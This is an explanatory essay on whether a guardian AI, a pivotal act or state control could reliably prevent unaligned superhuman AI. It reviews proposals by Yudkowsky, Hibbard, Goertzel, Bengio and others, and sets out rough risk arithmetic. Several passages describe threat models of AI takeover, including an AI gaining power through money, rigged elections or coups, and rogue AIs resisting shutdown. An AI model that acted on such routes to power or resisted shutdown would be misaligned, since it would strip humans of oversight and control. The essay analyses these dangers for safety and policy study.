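# Can a guardian AI or a central authority reliably prevent unaligned superhuman AI?

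## The question and the proposals behind it

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most research on the safety of such systems studies how a team can give its own AI the right goals or keep that AI under control. Even if one team succeeds completely, a team in another company or country can still build an AI that nobody controls. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the field's proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. They argued that people frequently forget that making some systems safe is not enough. A proposal also needs a mechanism that leaves most AIs, perhaps nearly all of them, either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm.

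Two proposals would supply that mechanism. One gives an aligned, highly capable AI, called a guardian AI, the task and the power to stop dangerous ones. Under the other, states jointly control who may build powerful AI. Both create a central authority with the final say over what everyone else may build. The question is whether any such authority could reliably stop dangerous AI without becoming a danger itself.

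*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines alignment roughly as the fit between an AI's behaviour and the values of some person, some institution or humanity as a whole, and describes the problem of achieving it as unsolved. The definition leaves open whose values count, so an AI that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator. An unaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its makers or the public want, and it is called rogue or hostile once it acts on those goals outside human control.

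Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on example data. Training takes very many chips, but running the finished model, called inference, takes few. The weights fit in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. As Burden et al. explain, a developer can also adapt a copy of a trained language model to a new task much faster than anyone could train the original. A copy of a safe model therefore may not stay safe, and a state that can find a giant training run may have far more trouble finding a stolen file.

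### Local and global solutions

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which affect a single AI, from global solutions, which affect every AI that anyone might build. Alignment is local, and so is "boxing", the confinement of an AI to a closed environment. A local solution can become global if an outside mechanism, such as an international agreement, spreads it, or if the first AI built on it becomes the only power in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that second outcome a singleton, a world order with a single top-level decision-maker that can prevent threats to its own position. Proposals for state control rely on an international agreement, and proposals for a guardian AI rely on a singleton.

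Turchin and colleagues sorted the global solutions by how many AIs would eventually exist:

1. No AI. A ban, or some other obstacle, keeps anyone from building or using the technology.
2. One AI. The first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of any others.
3. A net of AIs. Many AIs balance and police each other, so that no rogue AI can take over.
4. Humans inside AI. People become part of the AI, or augment themselves with it.

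The guardian AI belongs under "one AI". State control belongs mostly under "no AI", where Turchin and colleagues put bans and limits on any scarce resource needed to build AI, such as supercomputers, programmers, chip factories or electricity. They counted around 200 chip factories in the world and noted that closing them might come too late, because enough computers may already exist. State control moves to "one AI" when states forbid private development and then build one system together. The classification includes such a project under the name "AI CERN", after the European physics laboratory.

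Sorting the proposals by number of AIs also obscures how similar a guardian AI and a state ban are in who decides. Each needs a body that can overrule everyone else on Earth. Turchin and colleagues came close to making this point when they wrote that a UN agency strong enough to enforce a ban would be functionally equivalent to a world government designed to contain AI. They also thought that a guardian built by common effort might need a world government to create it.

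The net of AIs is the real alternative to a central authority. Its members' combined intelligence would exceed that of any single rogue, and they could suppress it as an immune system suppresses a cancerous cell. Their goals would also differ, so a mistake in specifying one AI's goal would not determine everyone's future. For this to work, the AIs must benefit from cooperating and have a peaceful way to resolve conflicts. Even then, a rogue could launch a fast local attack, for instance with an engineered virus, before the others reacted. Turchin and colleagues thought many AIs could probably watch each other closely enough to prevent that. They left open whether the net would be stable, collapse into war or end in dictatorship by a single AI.

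Putting humans inside the AI, through brain implants or computer emulations of human brains, would not remove the need for police. Bostrom objects that a more powerful AI that doesn't need humans may appear inside the merged system, and somebody would have to prevent that.

In their review, Turchin and colleagues rejected a ban on AI as unethical, because people would forgo its benefits, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is so intense. They judged that the world lacked the coordination to create a guardian AI jointly, and that an AI built to seize power would invite a pre-emptive attack from rival states. They preferred limited AI services that could grow into a policing system. Much of this is a judgement about the politics of 2019, though, and they acknowledged that one spectacular AI accident might make a global ban possible.

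### How the debate developed

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. Its early aim was to build what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. According to Burden et al., Yudkowsky expected that the first self-modifying AI beyond human level would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. If so, whoever made that first AI friendly would also have solved the problem of unfriendly AIs built by others.

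Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, thought this left out politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) he quoted the institute's document *Creating Friendly AI*, which predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting bright researchers. Hibbard answered that the AIs' goals would be chosen by the corporations and governments that owned the computers, since the most powerful AIs would need machines costing five billion dollars. Corporations would pursue profit, and governments would pursue political and military power. He argued that only regulation backed by a public movement, with an agency to monitor development, could make the AIs serve everyone. His prediction about ownership has held up. Sixteen years later, Turchin and colleagues found that most of the research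 came from around ten major companies.

Yudkowsky replied the next day, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), that Hibbard had misjudged the danger. He argued that few people want to destroy the world, but somebody could do it by accident by applying enormous computing power to AI without understanding it. He said he could write no guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher already understood enough to have written them. He also rejected six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's politics. The disagreement about speed probably mattered most. Hibbard's plan made sense if AI arrived gradually, with everyone's technology improving at about the same rate, but Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI improves itself so rapidly that it leaves everything else behind. He also denied that a government official could tell whether a design was safe by looking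 at it.

Later that month he challenged the advocates of regulation to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. Hibbard responded with a rule that any machine that learns and runs above a certain speed (he guessed 10^15 operations per second) must start with human happiness as its only goal. An algorithm would measure that happiness from faces, voices and body language. To enforce the rule, manufacturers would build a check into powerful chips so that large clusters stopped working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and international bodies would carry out inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The strict version allowed only a government project to build such machines, while a looser one allowed licensed private teams with embedded inspectors.

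In a message that Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this goal by making quintillions of tiny mannequins. Hibbard countered that any truly intelligent system would learn that human happiness involves family, freedom, a vocation and friends. Yudkowsky's argument was stronger, because knowing what makes people happy gives a system no reason to pursue it if its reward comes from smiles.

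But the mannequins don't count against the chip checks. Officials can enforce a limit on size without judging an AI's values, so the complaint that they cannot tell a safe design from an unsafe one doesn't apply, at least until the government's own project needs approval. The limit's weakness, which Hibbard recognized, is that it would be set in the wrong place if somebody reached human-level intelligence at only 10^11 operations per second.

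In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked whether the institute intended to build AI before any other organisation and have it take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government action? His questions present a guardian AI and state control as the only two options.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) reluctantly proposed a guardian AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. It would be mildly superhuman and would hold back dangerous technology for a limited time while people worked out what they wanted. He supported the idea largely because he thought the alternatives would fail. He argued that regulators are slow and unsophisticated compared with the technology, and that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity. He thought Friendly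 AI in Yudkowsky's sense would need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. Meanwhile, he argued, individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less money and skill, and human monitoring is falling further behind.

The argument also depends on a limited overseer being much easier to build than a full Friendly AI. Goertzel thought this was common sense. Critics cited by Turchin and colleagues replied that building a safe overseer would require solving almost all the same problems. If they are right, the proposal loses most of its appeal. The proposal also faces a political problem. Goertzel conceded that somebody would have to install the system, either one party acting without everybody else's permission or the most powerful governments cooperating more closely than they did in 2011.

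Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In May 2023 he wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AIs, it is not clear how they would prevent rogue ones. By September he had a partial answer. He supported regulation, and that spring he had signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful systems. But he argued in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that regulation would have gaps. Some jurisdictions would have weak rules or none, companies and armies would skimp on safety to compete, criminals would ignore the law, and the rules might come too late.

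Bengio therefore argued that humanity needed a "Plan B" in which a network of independent laboratories in several democracies would develop defensive AIs smarter than the rogue ones. This proposal combines Hibbard's rules with something like Goertzel's guardian, but divides control of the guardian among the laboratories because Bengio feared what a single holder might do with it. It assumes that someone can make the defensive AIs safe, which he admitted nobody yet knew how to guarantee.

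A simpler proposal is an outright ban. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues wrote that not many people argued for one, but a campaign has pressed for it since 2025. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported.

The question is pressing because people who run AI companies now describe superhuman AI as close. In late 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities. According to Common Dreams, he was implicitly reacting to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic. The week before, Alpöge had said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest unsolved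 problems in mathematics, while working with the company's chatbot Claude. Neither statement is strong evidence, since the proof was unverified and Wang's remarks are a forecast by someone whose company sells AI. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein dismissed the forecast altogether and saw the danger in the people who control the software. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. That omission matters whoever is right about the date, because Meta could go on building its own models even if Anthropic aligned its next one perfectly.

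## What reliable prevention would require

Meta can carry on regardless of what Anthropic achieves. This is one case of a wider problem that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. In his account, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. Each developer has to keep its frontier inside its range. One developer's caution does not bind the others, and Carlsmith notes that the pressure to take risks tends to grow with the number of developers.

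A reliable scheme has to keep all of them inside the safe range, and go on doing so. That gives five conditions for any guardian AI or system of state control:

1. It is in place before anyone builds the first dangerous system.
2. It covers every developer capable of building one.
3. It acts faster than the danger grows.
4. It lasts as long as people need it.
5. It does not itself become the danger.

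The conditions conflict because an authority that can find every developer and act within hours needs a great deal of power and few outside checks, which makes the authority itself more dangerous.

A guardian AI or central authority would have to be in place before the first dangerous system appears, which is difficult because nobody knows which system that will be. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio worries most about an algorithmic improvement that produces a sudden jump in intelligence when combined with the data and chips companies already use. An authority formed only after such a jump may be too late.

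How fast the authority must act depends partly on the alignment tax, which is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make an AI safe. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the explanatory website Arbital, considers unsafe systems that are ten times as productive as safe ones. It estimates that the share of world influence behind them would grow 30-fold to 1,000-fold per decade. At those rates, an unsafe project that began with a thousandth of the world's resources would hold between about 3% and about half of them after ten years. The essay guesses that society can probably handle a 10% gap in efficiency but probably can't handle a tenfold one. A lower alignment tax would leave fewer people with a reason to evade the authority.

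A global pause has to last until somebody can build superhuman AI safely, or indefinitely if nobody ever can. Carlsmith treats such a pause as a "waystation", which leaves open what should come after it.

### How small the yearly risk must be

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real scheme. Suppose a scheme has the same chance p of failing each year, independently of other years. Its chance of lasting T years without failure is then (1−p)^T. If p is 1%, the chance of lasting 50 years is about 61%. Raising that chance to 95% requires p to be about 0.1%. A 95% chance of lasting 200 years, the sort of term Goertzel had in mind for his AI Nanny, requires p to be about 0.026%.

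Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). People who never aged would still die in accidents eventually, and to live a million years they would have to cut their yearly risk of death to nearly zero. He thought humanity was in the same position, and that human institutions have rarely shown the competence needed to cut risk that far. A scheme for preventing unaligned AI wouldn't have to last nearly as long as a million years, but even 50 years is demanding.

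Coverage matters because risks add up across developers as well as across years. If twenty independent developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 18% a year, and a catastrophe within four years is more likely than not. To bring the combined chance down to 0.1% a year, each developer would have to reduce its own yearly chance to about 1 in 20,000. Closing nineteen of the twenty projects reduces the risk about as much as making every project twenty times safer, which is the quantitative case for restricting who may build superhuman AI.

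The same calculation has to include the risk from the authority itself. Suppose it cuts the danger from rogue AI to 0.05% a year but has a 0.5% yearly chance of becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove. The chance of avoiding both for 50 years is about 76%. That is better than the 61% chance with no authority and a 1% yearly risk from rogue AI, but well below 95%, so such an authority could be worth having without being reliable.

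The weakest assumption is that p stays constant, and whether it rises or falls may matter more than where it starts. If p starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of getting through 50 years rises to about 82% and hardly drops after that. If p doubles every decade, the chance falls to about 4%. Better inspections and safer designs lower p, while cheaper chips and better algorithms raise it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide halt, warns that AI able to automate much of its own development could speed up the search for algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

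### Layers that fail together

An authority can lower p by adding layers of protection, so that a dangerous project has to get past all of them. If two layers each miss 10% of dangerous projects and their misses are independent, only 1% get through. If both layers miss the same projects, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

Most real pairs of layers probably fall in between. If half of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats both layers, about 5.3% of projects get through, and a third layer with the same weakness only lowers that to about 5%.

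Several safeguards against dangerous AI could fail for the same reason. Export controls on chips, inspections of data centres and limits on the size of training runs all target large amounts of computing, so a method that needs little computing would get past all three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its own scheme would not be robust to such methods, and that secret facilities might also undermine it. A different kind of safeguard should therefore add more protection than a fourth rule about chips. For example, Bengio wants safe AI to help with cybersecurity and with detecting pathogens, and those defences could still work after the chip rules had failed, though he would not trust defensive AI alone.

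### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can build something dangerous without being malicious or greedy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes twenty nations that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the temperature drops for everyone. All twenty want what is best for the world, but the most optimistic nation decides for all of them, and the most optimistic of twenty estimates is probably too high.

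In their model, each of N agents estimates the true value of an action with an independent random error. If the action is harmful, each agent has some chance p of wrongly judging it beneficial, and the chance that at least one does so is 1−(1−p)^N. Their example uses normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 and an action whose true value is −1, so a single agent misjudges it about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with twenty the formula gives 97%. The model leaves out commercial rivalry, which would presumably make harmful action more likely in the case of AI.

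Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents should share their information, allow for the chance that they are too optimistic, or defer to the group, for instance through a majority vote. Laws can also stop people from acting alone. But national laws leave the same problem between nations, because the nation most optimistic about a project is the most likely to permit it. Voting works only if somebody can stop a nation that ignores the result. In one of their examples, four of five nations agree to respect a vote, while the fifth wants to take part and intends to go ahead whatever the result.

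*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* replies that the unilateralist's curse affects only agents who naively act on their own impression. A rational agent would ask why nobody else has acted and become more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues had already accepted this. In one version of their model, the best rule is to act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. But they doubted that real people could usually do this calculation. It also normally requires some idea of how many others could act, which is hard to know if some projects are secret. Even if other developers follow the rule, a single one who ignores it can still do the damage.

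*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on another concession by Bostrom and colleagues, that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successes may be more memorable than failures. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, and a reason to keep any AI authority out of other matters. It is much weaker for actions that could kill everyone, because nobody would have survived to record a case that went wrong.

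The curse also works in reverse when any member can block an action, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If each had the same 16% chance of wrongly opposing a justified intervention, the chance of a wrongful veto would be about 58%. An authority will act too often if any member can act alone and too seldom if any member can veto. Majority voting did well in the model because it follows the middle estimate instead of an extreme one.

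### How many people have to cooperate

In 2008, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if one person or small group defects. A majority strategy needs cooperation from most of a large existing group, such as a legislature or the countries of the UN. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money for a specific task. He called unanimous strategies unworkable and thought majority strategies could sometimes succeed if they had decades to work. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is much easier than changing world politics.

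Which strategy can work depends on what AI turns out to be capable of. If the first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones, laws that make most AIs safe might be enough. But if the first AI to pass some threshold can overpower everyone else, as Yudkowsky still thought likely, one group has to make it friendly on the first try, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard.

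He also described a hopeless case, in which one hostile AI can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and no AI can stop researchers from building more. He compared it to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. He thought this case unlikely, but he applied the same comparison to AIs that deliberately stay below some level of capability. Unless they can defeat or prevent AIs without that limit, researchers can keep building AIs until a hostile one appears. A mildly superhuman guardian such as Goertzel's would have to meet the same requirement.

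A guardian AI is a local strategy if one group builds it. Yudkowsky held that halting a technology tends to require unanimity, but states with enough power to physically stop the others don't need everyone's consent. A ban by states can therefore work as a majority strategy while dangerous projects are large and visible. It requires unanimity again once a small group can build superhuman AI undetected.

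### If people can recover from a failure

The arithmetic so far treats a single failure as fatal. Bengio's FAQ allows for survival. It asks experts to assign probabilities to four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will intentionally give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
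- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will still prevent a catastrophe.

The estimated risk is PA × (1 − (1−PB)(1−PC)) × (1−PD). If every probability is 50%, again as an illustration, the risk is about 19%. Raising PD to 90% cuts it to under 4%.

The same correction applies to the yearly figures. If a scheme lets a dangerous AI through in 1% of years, and defences hold 90% of the time, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 50 years. So the objection is right that prevention can be imperfect if defences are good. But with twenty unrestrained developers and an 18% yearly failure rate, defences would have to hold about 99.4% of the time to give the same 95% chance. Bengio's formula makes this easy to miss because it covers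 only one episode. Defences with a 90% chance of holding against each attack have only a 35% chance of holding against ten independent attacks.

Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. That works if dangerous users are rare. If the original users include 1,000 dangerous people, a randomly chosen thousandth of them all would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. The authority therefore has to choose carefully who gets access as well as how many people do. Bengio wants ethical, trained handlers, with a committee making the important decisions.

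If failures were recoverable, an authority could also miss some projects at first without losing everything, and learn from them so that p falls over time. But a failure is recoverable only if people can survive the attack and notice the harm in time. Bengio points out that society built its existing protections against humans, and it is unclear how well they would hold against a stronger intelligence. Bostrom and colleagues warn that even when people can undo an action, the damage may come before anyone notices the problem. They give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. An AI that can copy itself might likewise be easiest to stop while it still seems harmless.

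## How a guardian AI would gain and use its power

Goertzel gave his AI Nanny the job of catching a dangerous AI while it still seems harmless. Somebody would build the Nanny before anyone built something worse, and it would gain power over the whole world. It would then watch for dangerous technology, decide what to stop, stop it, and eventually hand control to a successor. The early steps may be the hardest, because rival states can react to a guardian long before it works.

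### The AI Nanny and its premises

Goertzel called the Nanny mildly superhuman, but his own comparison is less modest: it would stand about as far above people as people stand above apes. It would draw on surveillance systems that cover both the internet and the physical world. It would also control a massive force of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in homes and other buildings. Its programmers would give it these goals:

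- Avoid changing its own preprogrammed goals.
- Avoid changing its own intelligence rapidly.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basics such as food, water and housing.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
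- Keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

He rested the case for building it on five premises:

1. People cannot practically halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less and less able to monitor the world's technology and head off disasters.
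4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would probably bring about a good Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technologies would be undesirable.

Goertzel treated the first four as claims of fact and the fifth as a value judgement. The first must mean that people cannot halt technology without help, since the Nanny would halt much of it. The fifth is hard to square with a 200-year term, although he said he picked that number for convenience. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) even allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

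A larger gap is that none of the premises covers the chance that the Nanny itself goes wrong. Goertzel admitted that the project would be risky. He answered "Oops" to the question of what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw after the launch, when nobody could undo it. He defended the project by arguing that the alternatives are worse, but that argument depends heavily on his pessimism about regulators and human monitoring.

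### Guardians with more or less intelligence

Turchin and colleagues described four levels of AI Nanny. At the simplest level, a surveillance network with little intelligence enforces a ban on self-improving AI. At the second, a large international project trains a system that relies more on stored knowledge than flexible reasoning. This level could include an "AI king", a computer emulation of a human brain that thinks faster than any living person and is used mainly to stop other AIs. The third level is the "AI police", a network of narrow AIs, each good at a limited task, that together keep self-improving AI from appearing. The highest level is Goertzel's Nanny, though Turchin and colleagues thought a weaker version might be clever enough to police research yet simple enough for people to control.

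Turchin has described how the AI police might come about in two steps. First, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries. It then extends its surveillance to everyone who might build unauthorized AI, predicts who is likely to try, and stops them in advance. He pointed out that China already uses a more limited system against ordinary crime.

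Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would be far more intelligent than the Nanny. It would rewrite itself until it far surpassed any person, and its design would preserve its friendly goals through every change. A separate AI would summarize the values and aspirations of all human beings. If the Friendly AI became the only power in the world, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. It would need no successor, because it would already be the kind of AI meant to succeed Goertzel's Nanny.

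A pivotal act is a single large action by the first holder of powerful AI that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. It requires much less of the AI than acting as a permanent guardian, because the AI needs only enough ability for one task and could then switch off.

| Guardian | Intelligence | What it does | When its power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI singleton | Far above human and rising | Protects and improves the world according to human values | No planned end |
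| AI Nanny | Somewhat above human and nearly fixed | Stops dangerous technology, relieves disease and scarcity | Within 200 years |
| AI police | Narrow systems only | Watches people and projects, stops unauthorized AI | When its operators decide |
| AI for one pivotal act | Enough for one task | Stops all other dangerous projects once | After the act, in principle |

The less intelligent a guardian is, the more depends on whoever runs it. The AI police might never develop dangerous goals of their own, but an intelligence service that ran them would hold power over every other country. The weakness of the pivotal act is that others can undo it. If the AI destroys all advanced chips, factories can make new ones, so it has to keep watch permanently and act again whenever somebody rebuilds, unless the first act gives people enough time to agree on something better.

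### The race to build it first

A guardian AI has to come early because other AIs in advanced stages of development would resist being shut down. Turchin and colleagues warned that this could start a war between AIs in which humanity might perish or become a hostage. One idea they considered was to gather the best researchers into a single project modelled on the Manhattan Project. If it ran years ahead of its competitors, it would have time to work on safety. They noted that the Manhattan Project's scientists had studied whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, while the Soviet Union later exploded a nuclear bomb over its own troops. This is weak evidence that the first project to develop a technology will be more careful than later ones, especially since the United States dropped two bombs on cities within a month of its first test.

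For a similar reason, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to gain a healthy lead, so that it could slow down at the critical moment and spend the extra time on alignment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race would leave the world less time for alignment and draw resources away from safety research. Developers who skip safety may well finish first, and a 2020 survey cited in the paper found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

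*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example of why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superhuman AI, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome just as bad as losing control of its own AI. Racing then carries a 10% chance of disaster and restraint a 20% chance, so a government concerned only with its own survival will race. The example assumes that an American AI would remove the Chinese threat, which is the purpose of a guardian. But if inspections could cut the chance of China building one from 20% to 5%, restraint would become the safer choice.

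"The Manhattan Trap" argues that the reason for racing to build superhuman AI also makes the race dangerous. A race makes sense only if the first superhuman AI gives its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower other states despite their nuclear weapons. That prospect gives rivals good reason to attack the project before it finishes. The project also needs a very rapid jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and a rapid jump leaves little time to develop new methods of control. If the project succeeds, the few people in charge of the AI gain the same advantage over their own country, which makes a coup far more likely to succeed. For example, if a project had an 80% chance of getting past each of these three dangers, it would have about a 51% chance of getting past them all.

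Better security helps the project keep its lead by stopping rivals from stealing its research or weights, but it also gives those rivals more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might not realize what superhuman AI can do, in which case there is nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, although its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or rivals might expect to win the race themselves, which would mean the race is close and nobody has a lead they could use for safety work.

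A sceptic can reject this argument by denying that the first superhuman AI will give anyone a decisive advantage. Someone who wants one country to build a guardian cannot make the same objection, because the guardian would have to be able to overpower other states to stop them from building AI.

### Two routes to power

Goertzel's two routes, action by one party and agreement among the most powerful governments, carry different risks.

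A party acting alone could start gaining power without weapons. Turchin and colleagues described a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark in which the first AI earns money and later rigs elections or stages coups. They also imagined an AI so good at finding agreements that every country wants it as a negotiator. Military methods might be faster. Kaj Sotala argued that even an AI that cannot improve itself might gain a decisive advantage by designing weapons or planning strategy. Turchin and colleagues added that a narrow AI might work out how a nuclear superpower could strike with little chance of retaliation.

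Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts. Even if he is right, a guardian project could provoke a war if its rivals believed it could disarm them.

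Creating a guardian by agreement avoids a surprise takeover, but it needs far more cooperation than governments have shown. Goertzel expected leaders to cooperate more easily once the dangers became obvious. Turchin and colleagues thought countries might give up their sovereignty to create a guardian if an AI-based computer virus had devastated the world's infrastructure. In one version of their plan, most countries join peacefully, but the remaining "rogue states" are brought in by force.

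An agreed project would make it harder for the builders to hide an override that makes the guardian obey only them. Goertzel recommended an open, international and democratic process for this reason. He also suggested a weaker safeguard, that builders might resist the temptation to add an override because anyone who suspected one could capture and torture them for the password. However, publishing the design would also let rivals copy it.

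### Whether somebody must perform a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act begins with the claim that any AI powerful enough to be really useful could also destroy the world, and so needs active safety measures, as a nuclear reactor does. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* adds that people might not be able to coordinate well enough to prevent other, unaligned AIs, but that the first AI might be intelligent enough to prevent them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, quote a well-known example of such an act, "melting all GPUs", the chips on which developers train most AI models.

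The argument is strongest when other dangerous projects are close behind. There may be time for laws and treaties if the next team needs five years, but probably not if it needs three months.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning such an act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Other institutions will not want to work with a team that intends to shut down their projects by force. As the team grows, its members will start to distrust colleagues who might oppose the plan. If the team ever gets a powerful AI, its members will be under pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Critch accepted that humanity should have ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AI developers planning to do it themselves.

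Turchin and colleagues had earlier argued that if an American AI shut down a project in China, international law could treat that as an act of war. Even advising developers to program an AI for world takeover might have legal consequences, they added, since governments could classify the AI as a cyberweapon. Researchers might then stop publishing safety methods that depend on a takeover, so other developers could not learn from them.

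A defender of the pivotal act can answer that governments may not move in time. Turchin and colleagues found no agreement on what would count as a credible alarm, and a government that sees a demonstration of dangerous AI may decide to build its own. The defender can also say that rivals will fear any team with such a powerful AI, whatever the team says it intends. A third reply is that the act need not be secret or hostile, because a government could authorize it. This last reply is a large concession, because it moves the decision from the developer to a public body, which is close to what Critch wanted.

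Critch's objections are strongest against a plan that a developer adopts years ahead, while other options are open, and much weaker if a second team is weeks away from building an unaligned AI and no government will act. But the developer has to prepare before it knows which situation it will face, and then judge for itself whether the emergency has come. If several teams could perform the act, the most alarmed one will act first, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

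### Rivals and sabotage

Other states can act before any team is ready for a pivotal act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state gets close to superhuman AI, others sabotage its project covertly or through open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on its facilities as a last resort. Since every state expects this, none tries to build superhuman AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing incentives states already have, not calling for attacks.

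If the standoff held, it would help prevent unaligned superhuman AI without a guardian. It would also prevent anyone from building a guardian, because a rival state cannot easily tell a guardian project from any other attempt at superhuman AI, and would have reason to fear the project even if it could.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of this kind may arise by default. It describes threats escalating from cyberattacks and the deliberate corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it.

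Better security could remove the second condition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that advanced projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would carry out the threat. Superhuman AI is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and the danger would seem far more real if a rival's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The threat may therefore fail to deter rivals early on because it isn't believable, and become believable only when the risk of war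 is highest.

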